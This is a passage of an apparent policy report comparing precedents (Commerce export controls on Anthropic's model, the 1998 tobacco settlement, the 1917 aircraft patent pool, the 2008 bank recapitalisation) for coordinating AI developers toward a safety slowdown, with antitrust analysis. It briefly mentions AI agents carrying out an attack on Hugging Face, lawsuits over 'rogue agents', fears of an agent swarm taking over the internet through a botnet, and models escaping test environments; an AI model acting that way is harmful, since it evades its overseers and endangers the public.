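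Anthropic never sued over the order, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts. It called the order a misunderstanding and thanked the administration for working to resolve it. This was probably sensible, because a lawsuit might not have lifted the controls much sooner. Judge Lin took 17 days to grant Anthropic a temporary injunction in the Pentagon case, and the export controls lasted 18 days. A company whose newest model loses value every week may do better to negotiate than to sue, even when it has a good case.

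### Licenses in exchange for revenue

An earlier case shows that the government can set conditions for an export license that have little to do with security. In April 2025 Commerce began to require licenses for Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, chips the companies had designed for the Chinese market to stay within earlier export limits. That August the two companies agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling those chips in China in exchange for the licenses. Trump said he had first asked Nvidia for 20%.

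The arrangement was legally doubtful. The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging fees for license applications, and the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports. But the companies wanted the Chinese sales and had no interest in suing. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not yet published a regulation implementing the payment, so the agreement is better evidence of what companies will accept than of what the government can enforce.

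Nvidia and AMD are direct competitors, yet they accepted the same revenue share at the same time without needing an agreement with each other. Commerce could use licenses in the same way to set uniform safety terms for AI developers, for instance by licensing each new model on condition that its developer pass an agreed test for dangerous cyber capabilities. That condition would be easier to defend than a share of revenue because it would at least address the risk that justified the control.

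### The same letter to every developer

Commerce got results faster than any of the courts discussed earlier. Anthropic complied within hours, while Yahoo held out for weeks under the threat of an escalating fine. But the order badly disrupted the work of people who had done nothing wrong, including Legion's programmers and organizations that were using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems. Semafor reports that European officials and other US allies were frustrated at their new dependence on decisions in Washington.

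The order also left Anthropic's rivals unrestricted. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, and Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Yet on 26 June OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners. Nobody has reported a similar letter to OpenAI. OpenAI may have feared one, or it may have been following the approach to new models that the White House set out in its 2 June executive order.

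Suppose Commerce sent identical letters to every American frontier developer on the same day, covering any new model above a certain level of capability. Each company would have to keep its new model from foreigners, and at first probably from everyone. Commerce could then license all the models on the same conditions. This parallel duty would remove much of the fear of losing customers to a less cautious American rival. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the standard applied to Fable 5 would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied it across the industry. Anthropic meant this as an objection, but a government that wanted a pause in releases might see it as a reason to apply the standard.

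Letters to every company would be easier to challenge in court than a letter to one. They would look like a general rule, and Liccardo and his colleagues had already asked whether Commerce would use public rulemaking if it meant to apply the control generally. More companies would be affected, so a lawsuit would also be more likely. The letters would not bind Chinese developers, and Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5.

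Even if the letters survived in court, they would control who receives a model without directly limiting training. A developer that trains a model in an American data center, with American staff, exports nothing. Lutnick's letter left Anthropic's American employees free to use Mythos 5 internally and to work on its successor. A company that cannot serve a model to customers might even use the idle chips for training.

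Export controls could still slow training indirectly. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, and a control on an unfinished model's weights could bar them from working on it. But the effect would depend on how many of a company's researchers were foreign, and the control would bar foreign safety researchers too. Losing foreign customers would also leave less money for the next training run. The administration's threat in October to use export controls again therefore put the companies' sales at much greater risk than their training runs.

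## The 1998 tobacco settlement: binding an industry through litigation

The Commerce Department's letter took Anthropic's newest models offline within hours but left its competitors free to keep selling theirs. American states' litigation against the cigarette industry in the 1990s took four and a half years, but by the end nearly every manufacturer in the country had accepted the same restrictions.

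Mississippi sued first, in May 1994, to make cigarette companies pay for treating sick smokers. Sixteen states had sued by October 1996. Their main targets were Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard, which together sold 98% of American cigarettes. The states accused the companies of concealing how harmful and addictive smoking was, and of deliberately attracting children.

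The tobacco companies wanted one national deal instead of lawsuits all over the country, according to *A.D. Bedell Wholesale Company, Inc. v. Philip Morris Incorporated* (2001), a federal appeals ruling by the Third Circuit on a later challenge to the settlement. In June 1997, they and the attorneys general asked Congress for a law under which the companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept oversight by the Food and Drug Administration. In return, the law would have barred class actions against the companies without their consent and exempted their cooperation under the deal from antitrust law. Congress rejected the plan in the spring of 1998.

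The negotiators continued without Congress. On 23 November 1998 the four companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The other four states, including Mississippi, had settled separately. The companies agreed to pay about $200 billion over the first 25 years, and the annual payments have no end date.

### What the companies accepted

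The *Master Settlement Agreement* banned cigarette advertising on billboards and public transport, cartoons in advertisements, and brand names on merchandise. It also dissolved the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, and prohibited agreements to suppress research. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's summary, the tobacco companies also agreed not to bring new challenges to tobacco-control laws that predated June 1998. They also promised not to lobby for spending the settlement money on things unrelated to tobacco or health. The companies accepted the restrictions in consent decrees, which a court can enforce like any other injunction.

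Most of these terms are parallel duties, but the advertising limits also worked as mutual restraint. Cigarette companies advertise partly to take smokers from each other, so a company that gave up billboards on its own might have lost customers to those that kept them. Giving them up together cost each company much less.

The four companies divide the annual payments according to their sales. If the bill for one year were $8 billion, a company with 25% of the group's sales would owe $2 billion. If it cut its prices and reached 30%, it would owe $2.4 billion, so part of what it gained from growing would go to the states. The Third Circuit thought this gave the companies a reason to match each other's price increases rather than compete on price.

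### How the settlement dealt with outsiders

A manufacturer that stayed out of the settlement had no settlement payments to recover from smokers, so it could undercut the companies that had signed. The settlement therefore pushed each state to pass an escrow law, which requires any manufacturer selling cigarettes in the state to either join the settlement or deposit money for every pack. The state can collect from the deposit if it later wins a case against the company. Otherwise, the company must wait at least twenty years to get its money back.

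Suppose a small company sold 10 million packs in 1998 and 12 million in 1999, in a market that did not grow. If it joined the settlement early, it owes nothing on sales up to its 1998 market share. It pays 19 cents on each of the 2 million extra packs, or $380,000. A newcomer that joins has no earlier sales to exempt, so it pays the same rate on all 12 million packs, or $2.28 million. A newcomer that refused to join had to deposit about 27 cents a pack in 2001, or $3.24 million on the same sales. The rate was due to reach 36 cents by 2007.

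The states also stood to lose money if outsiders gained market share. If the companies in the settlement lost ten percentage points of the market to outsiders, they could cut their payments by as much as 24%, or 3% for each point after the first two. A state expecting $100 million would then receive $76 million, but it would keep the full amount if it had passed the escrow law and enforced it diligently. Legislators therefore had a strong reason to protect the settling companies' market share.

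States acted on this quickly. The North Dakota House Finance and Taxation Committee's *Bill/Resolution No. HB 1153* (1999) records a hearing held less than two months after the signing, where Attorney General Heidi Heitkamp supported the state's bill. One legislator understood that passing it would guarantee the state 35% of its money. Heitkamp replied that payments would fall that far only if the manufacturers had lost a "tremendous amount" of market share.

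Twenty smaller manufacturers soon joined. Truth Initiative's *Master Settlement Agreement* puts the number that have signed since 1998 at about 40.

A state could try the same approach with AI developers by requiring any developer that sells there either to accept a common safety agreement or to deposit part of its local revenue to cover future claims. This could reach a Chinese company that sells subscriptions to Americans, but it would do little about a developer that publishes its model's weights for free.

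### Why the antitrust challenges failed

A.D. Bedell, a cigarette wholesaler, sued on behalf of about 900 wholesalers, claiming that the settlement had created a cartel. In June 2001 the Third Circuit agreed that the complaint described an antitrust violation, since an agreement that penalizes companies for selling more has much the same effect as one that limits output. But it ruled for the manufacturers. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, companies that petition the government are generally immune from antitrust claims, even if what they ask for would hurt competition. The court held that negotiating a settlement with sovereign states is a form of petitioning.

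The companies also claimed the immunity that covers a state's own acts, but the court rejected the claim. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) explains that the states had a clear policy of replacing competition with regulation but did not actively supervise what the companies did afterwards. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Freedom Holdings, which had not signed the settlement, challenged New York's escrow law. A judge dismissed its case in 2002, but an appeals court revived the antitrust claim in January 2004, as *Freedom Holdings Inc. v. Spitzer* recounts. After a trial, the same judge ruled for the state in 2009, and the appeals court upheld his decision in October 2010, according to FindLaw's *Freedom Holdings, Inc. v. Cuomo* (2010). The appeals court accepted that New York had acted on its own in passing the law, and that the law neither required nor authorized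 private companies to restrain trade.

Appeals courts disagree about when a conflict with antitrust law invalidates a state law. McDonald (2016) explains that two of them will strike down a state law that pressures companies into a clear antitrust violation, while five will do so only if the law explicitly authorizes or mandates the violation. McDonald favors the two courts' stricter approach. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, is among the more lenient five, so a similar law for AI developers would have a better chance of surviving there.

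These rulings would help frontier developers only if a government were a genuine party to the deal. The Third Circuit warned that companies cannot make an anticompetitive agreement immune by asking legislators to approve it afterwards. If five developers agreed among themselves to slow down and then showed the agreement to California's attorney general, *Bedell* would give them little protection. They would have a much stronger defense if the state had sued them and demanded the slowdown as a condition of dropping the case.

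### Prices, smoking and the protection of incumbents

The big manufacturers raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack the day after they signed, and by another 31 cents over the next fourteen months. The wholesalers calculated that 19 cents would have covered the settlement. This suggests that the companies passed on more than the full cost, although the court considered only the allegations and never tested the 19-cent figure.

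Smoking among high school students fell sharply after the settlement. In a federal survey, about 36% had recently smoked in 1997, compared with about 22% in 2003. Higher prices probably explain a good part of the decline, because teenagers have little money, but states were also raising cigarette taxes and running anti-smoking campaigns. The decline therefore shows that public health improved greatly after the settlement, but not how much of the improvement the settlement caused.

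The companies mostly kept to the visible terms, such as removing billboards, but they tested the vaguer ones. In 2002 a California judge found that R.J. Reynolds had advertised in magazines that many teenagers read, breaking the ban on targeting young people, and fined it $20 million. An appeals court upheld the finding but ordered the lower court to reconsider the fine. The manufacturers have also argued for years that states enforced their escrow laws too weakly to deserve full payment.

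The Cato Institute's *A.D. Bedell Wholesale Co. v. Philip Morris* condemns the settlement as a massive conspiracy in restraint of trade. The settlement's text partly supports this criticism, because one of its stated aims is to neutralize the cost advantage of companies that do not sign. But it did not fully protect the companies that signed. The Third Circuit cited reports that new discount brands had entered the market by 2001, some apparently without making their escrow payments.

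The states could tolerate this protection because they wanted cigarettes to cost more and people to buy fewer. A government that wanted slower AI development might accept the same bargain. The bargain would be harder to defend if it mainly raised prices for customers and kept out newcomers while the incumbents continued training at full speed.

### The claims against AI developers

By late November 2026, OpenAI faced lawsuits from at least eleven states. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states that sued on 14 October coordinated their cases, hired the same lawyers and used long identical passages, but filed in eight separate state courts.

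| Filed in 2026 | Who sued | Defendants | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Florida | OpenAI | Misleading safety claims and harm to children |
| September | Antitrust plaintiffs | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit | An illegal agreement to slow down |
| 14 October | Eight states, separately | OpenAI | Deception, harm to children and rogue agents |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit | Developing AI they cannot control |
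| 16 November | California | OpenAI | Unsafe testing that led to the Hugging Face attack |
| 17 November | Oregon | OpenAI | Deception and harm to children; seeks $2 billion |
| November | Virginia and Oregon, separately | Elon Musk's companies | Sexualized images made with the Grok chatbot |

People who say ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives have also sued OpenAI. The litigation group Tech Justice Law had filed a dozen such cases in California before adding four more in October, and the state's courts have combined many of them. These suits resemble ordinary product-liability cases, and compensation for past injuries would not by itself limit what OpenAI trains next.

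Several states want limits on AI development as well as safer chatbots. The eight states want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). In September, Florida asked the judge in its case to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

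The nonprofits' choice of defendants is the closest to that of the tobacco suits. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names five frontier developers together and asks a San Francisco court to stop them from developing more advanced models. But unlike the state's attorney general, private groups must show that they lost money or property before they can use this California law. The nonprofits also seek only an injunction, so the companies face no growing bill that might push them to settle.

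No group of states appears to have sued several frontier developers together. The Grok case shows one reason. Virginia argues that Musk's companies removed safeguards that most of the industry uses, so its case depends on the other developers having behaved better. By contrast, OpenAI's spokesman complained that California's suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). His complaint might help OpenAI's public defense, but it also supports suing the other labs.

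### A settlement that waits for the rivals

States may not need to sue every developer at once. In August 2026, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general who accused it of harming children through Facebook and Instagram. It agreed to pay about $12 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more only if its competitors accept comparable terms. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that TikTok, YouTube and Snap must take on "substantively equivalent obligations" to trigger the additional payment.

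Meta's limits on teenagers would also become stricter. The default overnight block would lengthen from six hours to nine, according to the Korea Times' *What could change for US teens on Instagram and Facebook* (2026). Teenagers now have a default limit of two hours a day across Meta's apps, which would stay in place alongside a new default limit of one hour per app. The settlement still needed a judge's approval when Meta announced it.

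This gives the states an incentive of about $5 billion to pursue Meta's competitors, much as the tobacco settlement gave them a reason to pursue small cigarette makers. Meta can accept moderate limits now without promising to keep stricter ones even if teenagers move to TikTok. But the competitors have little reason to accept limits voluntarily, so the plan depends on the states' separate cases against them.

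A settlement with OpenAI could work in the same way. OpenAI might agree to let outside evaluators start inspecting all its large training runs immediately, and to cap the size of those runs once Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX accept an equal cap. The restraint would be mutual, although each company would deal only with the states. This would also fit OpenAI's stated position, since its spokesman told reporters that the company wanted to work with Florida and other states on policies that apply to "the entire AI industry – not just one company".

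### Where the comparison with tobacco is weak

The states could estimate what smoking cost them. Health care for smokers cost more than $50 billion in 1993, according to the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019), and states paid part of that through Medicaid. No state has shown a comparable loss to its own budget from AI. The injuries in the ChatGPT cases are grave, but they mostly concern how a chatbot talks to vulnerable people. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence about the dangers of frontier development, but its direct victim was a company. Most of the harm the nonprofits fear has not happened, and judges are reluctant to close down a business over a risk whose size experts dispute.

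The evidence of deception also differs. Cigarette companies' internal papers, which began to leak in 1994, showed that executives had privately known what they publicly denied. AI executives have warned about their products for years, and the nonprofits quote those warnings at length. The warnings help prove that the companies foresaw the danger, but they make it harder to argue that the companies hid it. California avoids some of this difficulty by focusing on OpenAI's specific safety promises, which it says the company's conduct contradicted.

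Some states would also lose money if they succeeded. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued anyway, but the money might make the state reluctant to demand a long pause in training.

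Time may be the biggest obstacle. The tobacco companies signed four and a half years after Mississippi sued, and the main antitrust challenges continued for another twelve years. The states' case against Meta took just under three years from the first joint lawsuit in October 2023. Counting from Florida's suit in June 2026, a settlement with OpenAI would come in 2029 on Meta's timetable or at the end of 2030 on the tobacco companies'. Florida's judge could restrict OpenAI much sooner by granting the pending request, but that would not restrict its rivals.

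## Aircraft patents in 1917 and nine banks in 2008: rivals made to act together

The states took four and a half years to get the big cigarette companies to sign a common agreement. The federal government has twice gotten rivals to act together much faster. In 1917 it got competing aircraft manufacturers to share their patents about six months after the army and navy asked for help, and in October 2008 it got nine large banks to accept government capital in one day.

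### The dispute over the Wright patent

Orville and Wilbur Wright patented a way of keeping an airplane level by twisting its wings in opposite directions. Their rival Glenn Curtiss used hinged wing flaps instead, and in 1909 the Wrights sued him, claiming that their patent also covered the flaps. *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement* (Bittlingmayer, 1988) reports that Orville won in 1914, but Curtiss made a small change to his controls and the Wright company had to sue again. By 1915, every other manufacturer used flaps too.

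Wright-Martin had bought the patent from Orville for more than $1 million and wanted the money back. In December 1916 it demanded 5% of the price of every aircraft sold, with a minimum of $10,000 a year from each manufacturer. NASA (2024), in a history of its predecessor agency, describes an industry close to deadlock. Lawsuits had scared many manufacturers away, and Curtiss was demanding royalties on his own patents. The army had ordered 366 planes in 1916 and received only 64.

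In January 1917 the army and navy took the problem to that agency, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. First, at the committee's request, Congress set aside $1 million in March to acquire basic aircraft patents "by purchase, condemnation, donation, or otherwise". This let the committee threaten patent holders with condemnation, the taking of private property in return for compensation.

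Later that month the committee met the main manufacturers and proposed a patent pool like the one carmakers already used. It told them that legal action would be a last resort. The talks broke down after the United States entered the war in April, because the Allies wanted far more American planes, which would have made the royalties much larger than anyone had expected. The committee then capped the royalties, and by July it had a version that everyone could accept.

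The government also had a lot of business to offer. Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed in June and immediately received contracts worth millions of dollars, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, a history of the Wrights' disputes. Other large companies followed in July, and the Manufacturers Aircraft Association formed on 24 July to run the pool.

### How the patent pool worked

Each member let all the others use its patents on aircraft structures, but not on engines. A company paid $1,000 to join and $200 for every plane it built. Wright-Martin received $135 of the $200, Curtiss $40 and the association $25. Once the payments to Wright-Martin ended, Curtiss's share would rise to $175. Each of the two companies would stop receiving royalties when it had collected $2 million or its patent expired.

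Wright-Martin had been asking for $1,000 a plane, and some manufacturers had paid it. Under the pool it received less than a seventh of that. Bittlingmayer thinks the threat of government action probably explains both the low royalties and the timing of the agreement.

Members also had to share their future patents, normally for free. If a member thought a new invention deserved payment, three arbitrators decided whether it did, and nobody could appeal to the courts. Between 1929 and 1935, members brought 159 patents to arbitration. The arbitrators refused payment for 87 and awarded money for 51. A company could leave the pool, but the remaining members could keep using the patents it had already contributed.

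The government could also give one company's design to another to build. The designer would receive 1% of the purchase price, up to $50,000 for each model.

Critics immediately called the association an "aircraft trust". The attorney general reviewed the agreement in October 1917 and found it lawful. The next year the navy secretary again raised the possibility of condemnation, and the association's members accepted a 50 percent cut in royalties. NASA concludes that the critics never substantiated their charges, although the pool did favor large established companies over small inventors.

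### Whether the patents had blocked production

Some historians doubt that there was a deadlock. *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (Katznelson and Howells, 2015) argues that patents did not prevent anyone from building planes, and that officials invented the problem to persuade Congress to authorize condemnation, then used the threat to force royalties down. *How the US government invented and exploited the "patent troll" hold-up myth* (Oxford University Press, 2014), a summary of the same research, points out that the Wrights never obtained an injunction to stop Curtiss from manufacturing, even after they had beaten him in court. Curtiss went on to build the country's leading aviation business.

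There are other explanations for the industry's slow start. The army had ordered only 59 planes in the eight years before 1916, which gave manufacturers little reason to invest. Wright-Martin's 5% fee was not unusual, since the military was paying license fees of 18% for machine guns, according to *Patent Wars Sidebar*. Aircraft manufacturers also repeatedly told officials they were ready to fill larger orders.

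Patent Progress' *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers’ Patent* (2015) disputes one of this revision's main factual claims. The patents probably made planes more expensive and discouraged some newcomers, but inexperience and a lack of orders likely held back production more.

If the skeptics are right, the case is even stronger evidence of the government's power, because officials would have gotten rivals to share their patents on cheap terms when the companies had no urgent need to. It would also be a warning that officials who want companies to act together have a reason to exaggerate the emergency.

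### The Justice Department's lawsuit

The aircraft patent pool lasted 58 years. By 1933 Wright-Martin, Curtiss and their successors had received $2 million each, and all other patent holders together had received $360,000. The pool remained in place after at least four major public investigations up to 1935.

The Justice Department sued the association and 20 manufacturers in March 1972. The members had been working under an amended agreement since 1928. The department objected in its *Complaint* (1972) that each member automatically got a license to the others' present and future patents, and that no member could buy an outside inventor's patent for its exclusive use. It argued that this gave the companies less reason to compete in research and delayed new inventions. The eight largest aircraft companies, which did 88% of the industry's work in 1966, all belonged to the association.

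The companies agreed to dissolve the association, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York entered final judgment on 12 November 1975 (*Supplementary Order*, 1975). The case settled, so the department's factual claims were never tested at trial. Bittlingmayer finds them hard to believe, because airlines switched between manufacturers far too often for a cartel to have existed. Douglas, for example, had built 93% of the US passenger fleet in 1944 but only 27% in 1965. Patents in the pool also made up less than 8% of new aerospace patents between 1968 and 1972.

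Donald Baker, a department official, called the pool a kind of insurance "against being out innovated by others". AI companies that agree to slow down want much the same insurance, so the department's theory still matters for them. The attorney general approved the pool in 1917, but a later administration sued anyway, so AI developers would be unwise to rely on an official's assurance that their agreement was legal.

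### Nine banks in one day

The Treasury had already tried persuasion. As credit markets tightened in the fall of 2007, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson urged financial institutions to raise capital, and they raised more than $83 billion in the second half of the year, according to Brookings (2018). Each did this separately, and it wasn't enough. By October 2008, Lehman Brothers had collapsed and banks were afraid to lend to one another.

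On 3 October Congress passed the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, which created the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Paulson and Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve chairman, had presented the program as a way to buy bad assets from banks. But the Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) notes that the law also permitted direct investment in the banks, and that Paulson switched to this within weeks because conditions were deteriorating so fast. The act defined troubled assets broadly enough to include a bank's own shares, but it did not require any bank to sell to the Treasury.

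Paulson summoned the heads of nine institutions to the Treasury on Monday 13 October. Bernanke attended, as did Sheila Bair, who ran the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Federal Reserve. The nine institutions held more than $11 trillion in assets, according to POGO's *Note to Treasury, Fed*.

| Institution | Government capital |
|---|---|
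| Citigroup | $25 billion |
| JPMorgan Chase | $25 billion |
| Wells Fargo | $25 billion |
| Bank of America | $15 billion |
| Merrill Lynch | $10 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | $10 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | $10 billion |
| Bank of New York Mellon | $3 billion |
| State Street | $2 billion |
| Total | $125 billion |

The terms were the same for every bank, though the amounts differed. Each bank would sell the government preferred shares that paid a dividend of 5% a year for five years and 9% after that. It would also give the government warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares at a set price, and accept limits on executive pay.

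Officials had prepared talking points for Paulson, which the campaign group Judicial Watch later obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Banks had to accept both the capital and a government guarantee for their new debt. According to the talking points, opting out would leave a bank "vulnerable and exposed". Regulators with the power to make the banks take the capital were in the room, and the talking points warned that if a bank did not want it, "your regulator will require it in any circumstance" (quoted in CNN's *Treasury pressed banks to take bailout* (2009)).

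Participants' later accounts describe some resistance. Richard Kovacevich of Wells Fargo objected that his bank did not need the money, and John Thain of Merrill Lynch asked about the limits on pay. Paulson replied to Kovacevich with much the same warning as in the talking points. All nine signed that day, each on a one-page form with four bullet points and a handwritten amount.

The Treasury announced the program the next morning and paid eight of the nine banks on 28 October. The ninth, Merrill Lynch, was about to become part of Bank of America, which received Merrill's share in January.

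### Why all nine had to accept

If only one bank had accepted government capital, its lenders would probably have concluded that it was in trouble. They might then have withdrawn their money, which could bring down even a sound bank. A weak bank therefore had a reason to refuse help it needed.

When all the big banks accept capital together, accepting it doesn't mark any one of them as weak. This works only if the strong banks join, and they have a good reason to refuse, because refusing would show their strength. The threat mattered most for banks like Wells Fargo, which believed they could manage without the money. The weaker banks needed the capital and could take it without standing out once the strong banks joined.

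Paulson told the public that all nine banks were healthy, as he had promised to do. In October 2009 the program's special inspector general, Neil Barofsky, reported that officials had been worried about several of them at the time (ABC News' *Government Watchdog Says Treasury and Fed Knew Bailed-Out Banks Were Not Healthy* (2009)). Citigroup needed another $20 billion within six weeks of the announcement. IBJ reported that Barofsky generally thought the government had acted properly, but found that the claim had damaged the program's credibility. So the arrangement protected the weak banks partly by misleading the public about them.

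The first nine banks also made it easier for others to apply. By the end of March 2009, the government had invested in 532 banks, according to Barofsky's office (SIGTARP, 2009).

### How quickly the banks left

In February 2009 Congress made repayment easier and imposed much stricter limits on bonuses at banks that still held the government's money. Five of the nine repaid a total of $50 billion in June, eight months after the meeting: JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Bank of New York Mellon and State Street. Bank of America and Wells Fargo repaid in December. Citigroup took longest, because the government had exchanged its original investment for ordinary shares and did not finish selling them until December 2010.

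Banks wanted to leave the program to escape the pay limits, and also because repaying showed investors that a bank could stand on its own. Once one bank repaid, the others looked worse for staying. The government let large banks leave without meeting its own criteria, while holding small banks to stricter standards, according to SIGTARP's *The Legacy of TARP's Bank Bailout Known as the Capital Purchase Program* (2015).

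The program was meant to get banks through a panic, so the quick exits don't mean that it failed. But they show that companies may leave a joint arrangement as soon as they can afford to. A pause in AI training would need to last until some safety condition was met, which might be long after the strongest developer wanted to leave.

### What made agreement possible

| | Aircraft manufacturers, 1917 | Banks, 2008 |
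|---|---|---|
| First participants | Eight companies | Nine companies |
| Time needed | About six months | One day |
| Terms | Same fee per plane; royalties for two patent owners | Same terms; amounts differed |
| If they refused | Government could take the patents | Regulators would require the capital |
| What they gained | Large orders; use of one another's patents | $125 billion; guarantees for new debt |
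| Antitrust protection | Attorney general's opinion, after the fact | Little needed, because each bank dealt with the Treasury |

The small number of companies helped in both cases. A single meeting was useful in 2008 because it gave the bank chiefs no time to organize resistance, and a long negotiation might have leaked and worsened the panic. But a single meeting was not essential. The aircraft talks broke down and then recovered because the government still had its threat and the manufacturers still wanted government orders.

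Identical terms saved time and made it harder for anyone to complain of unfair treatment. The aircraft pool still needed special payments for the two companies giving up the most. Wright-Martin had paid a little over $1 million for its patent, and the pool promised it up to $2 million.

The credible threat was probably the most important condition. In both cases, a company that refused would have ended up in roughly the same position, but on worse terms. Wright-Martin would have lost control of its patent, and Wells Fargo would have had to raise capital in a panic. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic was much weaker, because a judge might well have ruled against him.

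The government also changed both deals after the companies had signed. It cut the aircraft royalties in 1918 and tightened the banks' pay limits in 2009. AI developers asked to accept a modest limit on training would reasonably worry that the government would make it stricter later. They might insist on a fixed end date or a rule that only Congress could tighten the limit.

### Why AI developers are a harder case

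A president can easily gather a few AI companies, as Trump did in September 2026 when six of them signed a non-binding accord at the White House, but the other conditions are harder to reproduce.

Regulators could already inspect the banks' books, order them to hold more capital and, in the worst case, help close them down. No federal agency has comparable authority over frontier developers. A president who told them that their regulator would require a pause anyway would be bluffing, unless Congress had passed a law granting that authority.

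The banks also needed public support, because private investors had lost confidence in them. Investors are still eager to fund AI, as Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 showed. Developers might want other things from the government, such as electricity for data centers or protection from lawsuits, but they could probably survive without them.

The government asked aircraft manufacturers to produce more. American factories built 49 planes in 1914 and delivered 13,844 between April 1917 and November 1918. A manufacturer that lost some patent income could hope to earn much more from new orders. An AI developer that paused training would give up future products, and the government would have no obvious way to make up the loss through larger orders.

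Neither the aircraft companies nor the banks had to give up a lead over their rivals. The aircraft companies came closest, because the government could give one company's design to another, but the designer could keep improving its planes and win the next order. The strongest banks were still the strongest after they took the money and repaid it. In a pause, the leading AI developer would lose part of its advantage each month if others used the time to catch up. Compensating it for that loss would cost far more than Wright-Martin's $2 million.

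Taking capital in 2008 also became less embarrassing as more banks did it, whereas continuing to train becomes more profitable as more developers stop. The banks had to act only once, and the Treasury could confirm that they had by checking that the shares had arrived. In a training pause, companies would have to keep their promise every day, in data centers that their rivals can't inspect.

In this report's terms, the banks accepted parallel duties on the same day, while the aircraft pool was joint conduct. The pool is therefore a more promising model for sharing safety work than for a pause. For example, a developer that found how to reliably stop models from escaping a test environment could let all the others use the method, and arbitrators could set a payment if it had been expensive to discover. Every member would benefit from a rival's safety improvement if an accident at one company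 would bring lawsuits and restrictions on all of them.

AI developers keep many of their methods secret, so a company in such a pool could share its ordinary safety techniques while holding back any that also made its models more capable. The aircraft manufacturers mostly avoided this problem because patents are public, and each member could see what the others owned.

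## Antitrust law and the 2026 proposals for a joint slowdown

The government had to push the aircraft manufacturers and the banks into acting together. In 2026, however, the heads of several AI companies said they were willing to slow down, and Amodei asked the government to make it legal for the companies to discuss how. He thought they needed the government's help because antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade.

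### The employees' letter and Amodei's request

Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including senior executives, requested pacing tools for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that each company take enough time to test and safeguard its models, without halting training, and argued that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger.

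*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes what companies might agree on. They could set checkpoints, so that a model able to break into computer systems by itself would have to pass certain safety tests before anyone developed it further. They could also limit the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

Amodei thought the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The companies may have asked for more in private. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

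The word "waiver" is slightly misleading, because no president can suspend an antitrust statute. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can decide not to sue, but customers, competitors and state attorneys general still could. Full protection has to come from a new or existing act of Congress.

### How the other companies and the administration replied

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Musk wrote that Amodei was right. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. In the replies that news outlets quoted, none of the three promised to delay a particular model or training run.

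OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disagreed with Amodei about the waiver, saying OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need one. But those talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, not a deal to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Lehane could therefore have been right that OpenAI's talks needed no waiver, even if Amodei was right that the talks he wanted would need one.

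President Trump rejected the calls on 14 September, describing the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". He also said existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that he would not sign new rules for AI.

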